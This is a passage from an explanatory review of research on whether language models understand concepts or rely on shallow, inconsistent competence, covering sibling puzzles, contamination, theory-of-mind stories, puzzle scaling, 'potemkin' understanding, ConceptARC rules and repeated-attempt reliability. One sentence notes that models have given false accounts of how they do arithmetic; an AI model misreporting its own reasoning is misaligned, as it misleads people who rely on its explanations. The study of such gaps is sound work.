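Control questions about the same family ruled out the simplest explanations. One asked for the total number of girls. The answer is again M + 1, and reaching it also requires counting Alice. Models that had done very badly on the question about the brother did well on this one, and the large swings in accuracy between versions of the problem mostly disappeared. The models could read the numbers, add them and treat Alice as a girl, but they failed to combine these steps when they had to count sisters from her brother's point of view.

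Careless slips can't explain this pattern, because a capable but careless solver would miss every version about equally often. GPT-4 failed on one version almost every time and on another almost never. On the low-scoring versions, the most frequent answer was wrong, so a majority vote over repeated attempts would not have helped. The results fit shallow competence, or a patchwork, better than sound ability used unreliably. However, the study used only four to six versions of each problem, a limitation Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge, and that is too few to tell which feature of a version makes a model fail.

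Reasoning models did better but were still unreliable. On a version about friends instead of siblings, o1-mini scored 53% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 59%, although DeepSeek-R1 scores 97% on MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics problems. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends version. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were much steadier and scored above 70%, but o1-preview's accuracy ranged from under 60% to over 80% between versions of a longer problem about circles of colleagues. The journal version of the study dates from January 2026, but the newest of its main test models is o3-mini, from January 2025, so the study can't show whether the leading models of late 2026 still have the weakness.

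### How much do models remember?

The Alice study also shows how contamination can hide a weakness. Nezhurina and colleagues published the original problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June and solved nearly every version of it, even with Alice renamed Bob, but did badly on an unpublished variant that mentioned both Alice and Bob. To test whether leaked questions could produce this pattern of results, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of that problem, but it still did poorly on the variant with both names. Leakage can therefore produce this pattern, but the experiment doesn't prove that it did so for Claude, which was released only a month after the problem was published.

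Contamination is hard to measure directly because most companies keep their training data private. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried three indirect methods on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. In one, they searched the web for 513 of its questions and found much of the wording and the correct answer for 13.8% of them. A model could have seen those questions in training, but the search doesn't show whether it did.

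They then had GPT-4o reword 100 questions. Average accuracy over six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4%, but results varied widely by model. Llama 3.3 70B lost 14 points, whereas GPT-4o, which had written the new wording, gained 9. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Nezhurina and colleagues list the same model at 72% on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, so the most likely explanation for its low score here is a fault in the testing, such as cut-off or misread answers.

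The third method hides part of a question and asks the model to fill the gap. The models restored enough of the hidden text for Reddy M and Karmakar to flag 72.5% of the questions as memorised. But a model can also work out a hidden word from context, without having memorised the question. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, ran a similar check on other language tests and found that a model recovered 43 to 70% of hidden words in items made of two sentences. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the model recovered 23 to 35%. The 72.5% figure therefore does not show how much of MMLU the models have memorised. A drop in score on reworded questions is better evidence that memory had inflated the original score, provided the new questions are as clear as the old ones.

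### False beliefs and true ones

Published questions are also a problem for tests of theory of mind. Ullman's altered stories, such as the one with popcorn in a transparent bag, have been online since 2023, and so have many discussions of them. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) concluded that models such as GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many standard tests but remain brittle when the stories change slightly. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote 14 new stories, two for each of seven alterations, and gave them to newer models.

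Claude earned 10 of 14 points with its reasoning mode on and 7 with it off. GPT-5 earned 9.5, and DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini earned 9 each. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. With reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When asked why, it reversed its answer and pointed out that Jake had packed the toys. In this case the model had what it needed to answer correctly but did not use it at first, as the unreliable-competence explanation predicts. De Haan and colleagues likewise conclude that reasoning models in general find the right line of thought more dependably but have not gained a new kind of social reasoning.

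Every model failed on two of the seven alterations, except that GPT-5 got half marks on one of them. The first made a container transparent, and the second placed an object on top of something instead of inside it. In an example of the second, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu can see the flower on the suitcase when he comes back, but Claude answered that he would look on the chest. Its reasoning called the story a "classic false belief task".

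De Haan and colleagues suspect that these stories require the reader to picture the scene. Another possibility is that reasoning models too readily answer that a character is mistaken, which would cause errors here because the character can see the truth in both kinds of story. Some benchmark results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce support this second explanation. On a rephrased set of classic stories, o1-preview answered every question about false beliefs correctly but only 36% of those about true beliefs. GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, scored 38.5% on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones. Reasoning raised the average from 59.5% to 68% but shifted the errors from false-belief questions to true-belief ones. The tendency is not absolute, since Claude also handled a story in which a friend tells Jake what the box really contains. The experiment used two stories per alteration,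 so it can only suggest where the weakness lies.

### Taking away the words that matter

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did the opposite and removed essential words from tests of inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the first sentence might be "The committee met on Tuesday" and the second "The committee never met". Without the nouns, a reader can't tell who met or when, but "never" still hints at a contradiction.

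Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = 100 × (accuracy on damaged items − chance) / (accuracy on intact items − chance)

OLMo 3 32B, an open model, scored 89% on MNLI, a widely used inference benchmark where guessing scores about a third. With the nouns removed, its R was 70, so it still answered more than 70% of the items correctly. Across all the systems that answered directly, R ranged from 36 to 72 on MNLI but only from 14 to 29 on ANLI, a benchmark whose writers had to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, a reasoning model, had about the same R on both benchmarks, though on a smaller sample of the questions.

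The models might have memorised MNLI, or the damaged sentences might still contain cues. The researchers could check for memorisation in OLMo because its developers publish their training data. Performance held up no better on items whose text appeared in an earlier version of the data than on the rest. The researchers then made new items from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, which no model could have seen. Some imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues. When the researchers removed nouns, all eight language models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style items (50 to 75%) than on the others (37 to 57%). When they left only nouns and verbs, which removed words like "never" and "not", every model they tested kept more of its advantage on the items that avoided the cues. Memorisation can't explain this reversal, because the items were new.

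Yet the same models scored between 93 and 98% on the cue-free items when the sentences were intact. These findings are compatible because a cue can be enough to answer a question without being the only way to answer it. A pupil might notice that the longest option on a multiple-choice paper is usually correct and also know the subject. If the pupil passes with the questions blacked out, the paper was badly designed, but the pupil may still have answered from knowledge when the questions were readable. Similarly, accuracy on damaged sentences shows what a model can do with the cues alone, but not how it handles the full text.

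The high scores on new items do not prove flawless understanding either. The researchers kept only items on which volunteers, usually one per item, agreed with the intended answer, which favours easy cases. The models also kept some of their advantage on cue-free items without nouns, so other clues must have remained. To find out whether a model relies on the cue when the text is intact, researchers need questions where the cue points to the wrong answer, like the photograph of a cow on a beach.

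### Puzzles that grow longer

Apple researchers returned to the subject in June 2025 with a test that changes a puzzle's size but keeps its rules. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The same short method works for any number of disks. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero, even when they were given the method. Near that size they also wrote less reasoning, although they had not reached their token limit.

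Nezhurina and colleagues object that this design changes the difficulty and the length of the task together, so a failure can't be clearly attributed to poor generalisation. A simple calculation supports this objection. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so a model that gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, has a probability of p^(2ⁿ − 1) of producing a perfect solution. A model that follows the right method throughout but makes an average of one mistake per thousand moves (p = 0.999) would solve 88% of puzzles with 7 disks (127 moves), 36% with 10 disks (1,023 moves) and practically none with 15 disks (32,767 moves).

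Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), raised two more objections. First, the longest solutions would not fit within the models' output limits. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, several models wrote a correct one for 15 disks. Second, some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Apple had counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures.

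*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) reran the experiments and supported the second objection more than the first. When given only solvable river-crossing puzzles, models solved some with over 100 pairs. They still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages. The eight-disk solution takes only 255 moves, far too few for output limits to be the whole cause. Later that year, Meyerson and colleagues split a 20-disk puzzle into single moves in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. For each move, fresh copies of a model were given the rule for choosing it and voted on the answer. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Because the researchers supplied the method and divided the work, the result doesn't show that a model could organise such a task alone, but it does show that the model could apply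 the rule correctly almost every time, and that much of the collapse came from having to do so in one long, unchecked sequence.

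## Correct answers without the concept being tested

Besides altering a problem within the same task, researchers can test the same concept with different tasks, for example by asking a model to define it and then use it. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to write in that scheme, it paired "out" with "soft". When asked whether those two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

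The example comes from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). The paper calls such errors potemkins, after the fake villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. It gives a precise version of the idea that exams work on people because people misunderstand things in a few familiar ways.

### What an exam takes for granted

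Let X be the set of all strings that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions of a haiku and poems that might be haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function f from X to {0,1}, which gives a string 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f*. F_h is the set of interpretations that people hold, and F_l is the set that language models can have. F_h is small because people misunderstand the concept in only a few ways.

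A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings that exposes every human misunderstanding:

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Suppose people hold only three interpretations of "haiku". Some correctly believe that it has three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, some believe that the lines have 5, 8 and 5, and some accept any poem of three lines. A single 5-8-5 poem is then a keystone set, because only people with the correct interpretation will reject it. A model that accepts 5-7-5 poems only if they contain no comma will also reject the 5-8-5 poem and pass the test, but it will misjudge every haiku with a comma. Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model has potemkin understanding when f agrees with f* on all of S but f ≠ f*, and they call each string that the model gets wrong a potemkin.

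Keystones are therefore a valid test for models if F_l = F_h, or if every interpretation a model can have is at least one that people can have too. A single potemkin shows that neither condition holds. A model that gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right should still do about as well on the exam's other questions, but its score no longer guarantees that it can use the concept outside the exam.

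The framework assumes that each model has one fixed interpretation of a concept. A model that answers the same question differently on different attempts has no single interpretation, and one wrong answer may be a slip. Potemkins could therefore reflect shallow competence or a sound ability that the model uses unreliably.

### Defining a concept and using it

The study covered seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It used 32 concepts from three domains: 12 literary techniques such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory such as the zero-sum game, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Each model defined every concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. A model that had defined a concept correctly then had to use it in three ways.

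| Task | Example | Reported potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generate | Write an example that also meets extra conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 0.40 | 40% |

The reported rate for classification is twice the share of wrong answers. Classification is a choice between yes and no, so guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the researchers rescaled the errors to make guessing equal to 1:

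potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models were right 72.5% of the time. The doubling confuses readers, because an ordinary error rate of 55% would be worse than guessing. The other two rates are not doubled, so classification looks like the task with the most errors when it had the fewest.

The choice of keystone is the study's weakest step. Mancoridis and colleagues reasoned that a person who can define a haiku has understood haikus, so they counted a correct definition as a keystone. But students often memorise a definition for an exam and then can't apply it, which is why teachers also set exercises. If so, a definition isn't a keystone even for people, and a model that defines a concept but misuses it is doing what people also do.

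The researchers anticipated part of this objection. They also tested models by requiring them to classify several examples correctly, then checking whether they could get ten more right. The longer test improved results only modestly, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to recited definitions. However, ten correct answers is a demanding standard, because a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each question right would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

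Some of the errors may also come from the tests themselves. For the psychological biases, the models read posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct label was the majority vote of three psychologists. DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with the label 41% of the time, and another psychologist would probably have agreed with the model in some of those cases. In game theory, where the answers follow from definitions, it was wrong on only 9% of the classification questions.

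The generation tasks added conditions that had little to do with the concept. A model might be asked to illustrate a literary technique with a passage about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity". In game theory, it might be asked to construct a payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (where nobody can gain without someone else losing) and no repeated numbers. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, but someone can know what the concept means and still make a mistake in such a table.

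These objections leave many errors unexplained. GPT-4o misclassified about a quarter of the literary examples, which had no extra conditions to meet and whose labels are less open to dispute. The study had no human comparison group, so it is unknown whether people would do better. The researchers used selected examples to argue that a person who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes.

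### Models as judges of their own examples

A model that misuses a concept might have a wrong but consistent idea of it, like the person who thinks haikus are 5-8-5, or it might have no consistent idea at all. To distinguish the two, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each one to the model that had written it and asked whether it was an example of the concept. The incoherence score is twice the share of cases in which the two answers conflicted, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 is what guessing would give.

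GPT-4o scored 0.64, which means that it contradicted itself in 32% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as badly overall, and in game theory its judgments of its own examples were no better than guesses. The average over all nine models was 0.22, or 11% of cases. Reasoning models were much more consistent. OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted itself in 1.5% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 2%, compared with 6.5% for DeepSeek-V3, the same company's model without reasoning training. It therefore seems that training can largely remove this kind of incoherence. But a low score doesn't show that a model understands a concept correctly, since a model that consistently treated haikus as having 5-8-5 syllables would score a perfect 0.

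A second automated procedure gave worse results, even for reasoning models. When a model correctly answered a question from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, it had to write five new questions on the same concept, answer them, and produce a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then graded the answers without being told which ones contained errors. The grades were wrong in 31% of cases, and doubling that gives a potemkin rate of 0.62.

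Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound because the procedure misses cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then wrongly approves it. It is a lower bound on mistakes, but a mistake need not come from misunderstanding the concept. The "subtle error" might leave the answer acceptable, or the model might slip when grading a long explanation. The two procedures also rank the models differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were by far the most incoherent about their own examples, yet Claude had the lowest rate on the second procedure and GPT-4o the third lowest. Gemini 2.0 was among the more coherent models but had the highest rate, 0.86. If both procedures measured a general lack of conceptual understanding, their rankings should be much more similar.

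### Later tests of the same gaps

All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. The study closest to a rerun is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which compared what ten models generated with how they judged it, in 3,951 cases covering 491 concepts. Agreement varied with the model and the type of test. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 wrote an example about a six-yard line and listed its attributes, then judged that the example did not have all of them. Gemini 2.5 is newer than the models in the original study and still contradicted itself, but it is well behind the leading models of late 2026.

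*CORE* (2025) asked models that had failed a mathematics exercise to describe the concept behind it, and in most cases they did so correctly. GPT-4o, for example, failed to apply the rational root theorem, which limits the fractions that can solve certain equations, but could then restate it. This shows that missing definitions seldom explain such failures, but because the researchers looked only at failures, they did not measure how often a model that knows a theorem misuses it.

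In tests of theory of mind, models may likewise recognise what a character in a story knows but fail to apply it when they answer further questions. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) found a large gap between the two on one benchmark, SimpleToM, but its size depended on the model and the kind of reasoning. Better prompts and further training each recovered part of the lost accuracy. If prompts alone recover accuracy, that is good evidence that the model had the ability and did not use it. Recovery through training is weaker evidence, because the model may have learned something new.

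*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (May 2026) gives a rare direct comparison between the mistakes of models and those of physics students. It gave students and three models a multiple-choice test on relative motion, and put each question to each model repeatedly. All three models were right almost every time on eleven questions. On a question about adding velocities, GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, chose the same wrong option every time, while Gemini 3 Flash was right nearly every time. GPT-5.2's consistent error alongside its consistent successes fits a patchwork of abilities much better than random slips.

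Both students and models failed another question. The students' errors were spread over several wrong options, whereas the models tended to settle on one. This does not show that F_l differs from F_h, because asking one model thirty times is like asking one student thirty times, and a student with a firm misconception would also keep giving the same wrong answer. A multiple-choice test also limits both groups to errors the examiner thought of.

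Whether a potemkin shows an absence of understanding is partly a philosophical question. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that the metaphor of a fake village is wrong for the rhyming example, because GPT-4o really could explain the scheme and recognise the error. People who can explain a concept can usually also apply and check it, so each ability is evidence of the others. In a model, these abilities may exist without being integrated. On this view, GPT-4o partly understood rhyme. The paper adds that behaviour can't show whether the mechanism for the missing ability is absent, unused, misapplied or overridden.

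For a forecaster, whether a model lacks an ability or has it but doesn't use it matters more than the choice of metaphor. A developer has to create a missing ability, but a prompt or a second pass in which the model checks its own draft may be enough to bring out an unused one. GPT-4o could have repaired its poem, since it could identify that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme.

### A person breathes but a dentist does not

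A model can also contradict itself between a general case and a particular one. In the thesis *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) reports that a model might judge it plausible that a person breathes but implausible that a dentist does. Porada and co-workers first published the experiment in 2021, using a version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, that they had trained to tell real events from random combinations of words.

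They tested consistency by climbing a hierarchy of concepts one step at a time, as from "penguin flies" to "bird flies" to "animal flies". Plausibility should usually change steadily, with perhaps one peak at the most fitting level (here, "bird"). If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the scores for three neighbouring levels, the middle one is out of line when

a₂ > max(a₁, a₃) or a₂ < min(a₁, a₃)

This happened in slightly more than half of all cases. Random scores would produce it in two-thirds, so RoBERTa's judgments followed the hierarchy only a little better than chance.

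Giving the model the hierarchy as extra input didn't help, but a rule that gave each event the highest score of any of its more general versions did. Under this rule, "a dentist breathes" scores at least as high as "a person breathes". The rule improved agreement with human judgments on both test sets. On one of them, the chance that the model ranked a plausible event above an implausible one rose from 67% to 74%. But the rule can't be right in general because, as Porada also points out, a person can give birth and a man can't. The experiment is good evidence that training on text can leave a model unable to make the simple inference from "people" to "dentists", but it isn't evidence that current models, which are vastly larger, still can't make it.

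### Producing an answer and recognising one

The physicist Richard Feynman wrote, "What I cannot create, I do not understand." West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, tested whether a model can create what it does not understand. They proposed that people who produce work as good as a model's will understand that kind of work better than the model does. With g for performance at generating and u for performance at understanding, the hypothesis for a task t is

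g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

where ε is some reasonably large gap.

In one set of experiments, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people each had to produce an answer, such as the next line of a dialogue, and to pick the right answer from a list. On 10 of 13 datasets, at least one of the models beat people at producing answers but did worse than people at picking them. GPT-4 was especially weak when the wrong options were subtle. When it had to choose the right summary of a news article, it scored 100% if the alternatives were obviously wrong and 19% if they were nearly right. People did consistently well in both cases.

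Writing an answer is easier than judging in one respect, because a writer can leave out anything it is unsure of, while a judge has to assess every item on the list. People also have this advantage when they write, so it doesn't explain why the models did worse than people only at judging.

In a second set of experiments, the models answered questions about text they had written themselves. GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design. West and colleagues assumed that people would make almost no mistakes about their own stories, and did not test this. The assumption is reasonable for a short story, but it means that they did not measure the size of the gap between people and models.

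Later work found that the gap is often reversed, with models better at checking answers than at producing them. Many methods for improving a model's answers depend on this, such as having the model write several solutions and a checker select the best. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts and found that they were better at verifying a fact than at stating it, but only for a certain range of exposure to the fact during training. The paper also cites earlier work in which models were better at producing than at checking on other kinds of task. There is therefore no general rule that models create more than they understand, since the gap's direction depends on the task and, for facts, on how often they appeared in training.

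Training can also narrow the gap. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) trained models to rank possible answers in the same order whether they were writing or judging. This raised the correlation between the two rankings by up to 27 percentage points compared with the best earlier method. The models also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when generating, and no worse at judging. Some of their errors in generation therefore probably came from failing to use knowledge they already applied when judging, although the training also rewarded correct answers directly.

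### Right answers from unintended rules

So far, the evidence of a missing concept has been a wrong answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined the reasons models gave for correct answers. It used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts such as "above and below", which is related to the ARC benchmark but easier. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

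People saw the puzzles as pictures, while the models received them either as pictures or as text grids in which a digit from 0 to 9 stood for each colour. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got 77.1% right on the text grids, compared with 66.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60.2% for Claude Sonnet 4. People got 73% right. By accuracy alone, o3 reasoned about these concepts at least as well as people.

The solvers also had to state their rule, and the researchers classified each one as expressing the intended concept, fitting the demonstrations without expressing it, or wrong even for the demonstrations. When o3 could write and run Python code, it scored 75.6%, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people.

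In one puzzle, each grid is a single row of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. A human solver and o3 both gave that rule. Claude's rule, which used digits to stand for the colours, was to find the digits that occur least often, sort them in ascending order and take the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. The two rules can easily agree. In the row 3 3 5 8 8, for example, 5 is both the middle digit and the only one that occurs once. But in the row 2 7 4, the middle digit is 7, while Claude's rule gives 4.

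Claude's rule fitted every demonstration and produced the right answer on the test grid, so it would be scored as correct. But the rule depends on the numerical order of the digits, which are arbitrary labels for colours. Swapping the digits for two colours might change the rule's answer to the same puzzle.

Beger and colleagues tried something similar with a newer model, GPT-5.2, on the original ARC puzzles. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "@", which have no natural order. Accuracy fell from 77% and 81% in two runs with digits to 63% and 67% with the symbols. They suggest that training on ARC puzzles had overfitted the model to the digits. Part of the drop might have come from the unfamiliar symbols being harder to read as a grid. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the puzzles, so what it had learned about the digits can explain only a minority of its successes.

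An unintended rule isn't always shallow. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini treated an empty area as outside a shape if the area connected to the edge of the grid. The researchers list this as a substitute for the concept of containment, but it is close to how a mathematician would define "outside", and it works for a closed shape of any form. The study measured how far models share the concepts people use on these puzzles. Whether a rule would carry over to new puzzles is a separate question, which the researchers judged case by case without testing the models on altered versions.

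The human figure is also uncertain, because for about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule they gave was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules had been unintended or wrong, the human share would rise from 7% to about 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. That is unlikely, since 91% of the rules that could be classified expressed the intended concept, but the true gap may be smaller than the measured one. People also never saw the text version, and they might have used number patterns as well if they had.

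Classifying the rules took judgment. When four team members independently sorted the same 192 rules, any two of them agreed on about 85% on average. The models' rules also varied between attempts. On a sample of 48 test grids, each model's rule fell into the same group on all three attempts only a little more than half the time, although overall accuracy was stable. A particular rule, such as Claude's for the middle colour, therefore shows what the model did on one attempt rather than a fixed belief about the puzzle.

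A model may not have used the rule it states to find its answer. It could have found the answer another way and then written a rule to fit, and models have given false accounts of how they do arithmetic. The stated rules are still useful evidence about the model's reasoning, because in more than 90% of cases they matched the grid the model produced, even when the grid was wrong.

### Rules that are better than the answers

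When the puzzles were shown as images, accuracy understated what the models understood. o3 solved only 5.6% of the puzzles without Python and 29.2% with Python, which let it use image-processing software. But its rule expressed the intended concept in 40.0% of the puzzles, so it often understood the change and then failed to produce the right grid. Gemini's gap was larger. It gave the intended rule in 23.5% of the puzzles and the correct grid in 5.8%.

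The most common errors were in seeing and drawing the grids. Models misjudged the size of a grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. Such errors occurred in about half of the picture puzzles for o3. Its score of 29.2% on those puzzles therefore understates its abstract reasoning, just as its 75.6% on text overstates how often it used the intended concepts.

The need to write out a grid also affects which concepts look hard. On text puzzles about counting, which usually have small answers, o3 got 80% right and people 61%. On puzzles about cleaning up a picture, which require copying most of a large grid without its stray marks, o3 got 47% and people 89%. Those scores alone are not enough to conclude that o3 had grasped counting but not cleanup, since the cleanup puzzles also require much more copying.

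Newer open models still handle some concepts much better than others. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B solved 83% of the puzzles about finding the centre but 36% of those about "same and different". Gemma 4 31B solved 80% and 44%. People in the data that Beger and colleagues used also found the centre easier, but the gap was much smaller, at 84% against 68%. Each concept's score barely changed across repeated runs of the newer models, so chance can't explain the differences. A patchwork of abilities would produce such differences, but accuracy alone can't show whether the models struggle with the concept of sameness or with some other demand of those puzzles, such as drawing the answer.

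## Easy questions asked many times

Asking a model the same question repeatedly helps to show whether it lacks an ability or has it and uses it unreliably. Models' outputs are usually partly random, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. A benchmark with only one attempt per question can't detect this. A model that scores 97% might fail the same 3% of questions every time and be completely reliable on the rest, or it might have a 3% chance of failing each question, in which case users couldn't rely on it completely for any of them.

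Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all k are. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With p = 0.97, pass@4 is above 99.999%, but pass^4 is 88.5% and pass^16 is 61.4%. Pass@k is the relevant figure when something, such as a proof checker, can pick out the right answer, while pass^k matters when nobody checks the answers or when a long task depends on every step going right.

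The formulas also help test whether errors are independent across attempts. A model that always failed the same 3% of questions would have a pass^4 of 97%, the same as its score on one attempt. The further the measured pass^k lies above p^k, the more the errors cluster on particular questions.

### Sixteen right answers

Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed Humanity's First Exam, the November 2026 benchmark with the coffee mugs, to measure this kind of reliability. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each made up of an original question and three variants that need the same skill. In one family, the pictures show words in coloured letters. One question asks for the colour of the second letter of each word, and the others ask about the third letter, the vowels or the second consonant.

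The researchers put every question to 18 models six times, without tools. Their strictest measure, family pass^4, requires sixteen correct answers, four on each question in the family. With six attempts per question, they calculated the chance that four attempts drawn from the six would all be correct:

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here c is the number of correct attempts, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A single failure in six attempts cuts a question's score to 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of its four questions' scores.

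The top five models got 96 to 98% of the questions right on one attempt, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4 of the 18 models, at 92.4%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 18.6%. The top five all scored 100% on family pass@4, which requires only one correct answer in sixteen.

From the near-perfect family pass@4, Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models seldom fail for lack of ability. The measure is too lenient to show this. A model that always solved one question in each family and always failed the other three would also score 100%. Comparing the stricter scores with what independent errors would produce is more informative:

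| Model | One attempt | Same question, four times: if independent | Measured | Whole family, sixteen times: if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 91.5% | 97.5% | 70.1% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 83.5% | 93.8% | 48.7% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 76.1% | 91.5% | 33.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 31.3% | 60.9% | 1.0% | 25.6% |

Errors cluster strongly on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four attempts (its pass@4), and four attempts would give a mix of right and wrong answers on only 0.4% of questions. Nearly all its errors came from the roughly 2% of questions it got wrong every time. GPT-6 Luna, one of the smallest models in the test, was much more erratic, with mixed results on about a quarter of the questions.

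Errors cluster much less within a family. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four questions in a family were independent, its score of 93.8% on single questions would give 77.4% for whole families. It got 80.5%. Among the 12 best models, in most families where a model failed at all, it failed on only one question and solved the other three on all six attempts. A model that couldn't identify colours, or couldn't count, would have failed several questions in the same family.

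Something about the individual question must cause these failures, and it often affects models from different companies. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three variants wrong only 11 times combined. A faulty question would produce the same pattern, although reviewers had removed the questions they found ambiguous. Claude Fable 5.2 audited the wrong answers and judged that about 3% might be defensible. Such cases matter most for the best models, because those models make so few errors.

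### What more reasoning repairs

Claude Fable 5.2 also sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% of them to visual perception. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, attributed 72%. These shares are high partly because 58% of the questions include pictures. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting (23%), often when one object partly hid another, as with keys bunched on a ring. More than half of the counting errors were near misses.

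Many current models let the user set how much reasoning they write before answering. When Kelly and colleagues raised this setting from low to high for Gemini 4 Carbon, its family pass^4 on mathematical and rule-following questions rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. On vision questions, it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Across all 18 models, more reasoning added an average of 28.5 points on questions with strict instructions about the form of the answer, but only 1.9 points on counting objects in pictures.

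The large gains on text questions are good evidence that the models had the ability but had not used it. Some failures show this directly. The graders found 132 cases, mostly from small models, in which a model made a mistake in a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different answer. The vision errors look more like a missing ability, though a narrow one, since the same models handled most similar pictures. More reasoning probably can't recover a detail the model never picked up from the image.

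### How the questions were chosen

These scores do not estimate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions modeled on failures that people had shared on social media. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and a variant only if a panel of seven models produced a failure on it. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. Later, the team dropped one variant from each family, choosing one that models solved most often if none had a known flaw.

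Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team had finished collecting questions, so the team did not choose questions based on those models' mistakes. But different models tend to fail the same questions, so the selection still lowers the newer models' scores. Even so, the newer models improved quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI's previous generation, scored 54.2% on family pass^4, compared with 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

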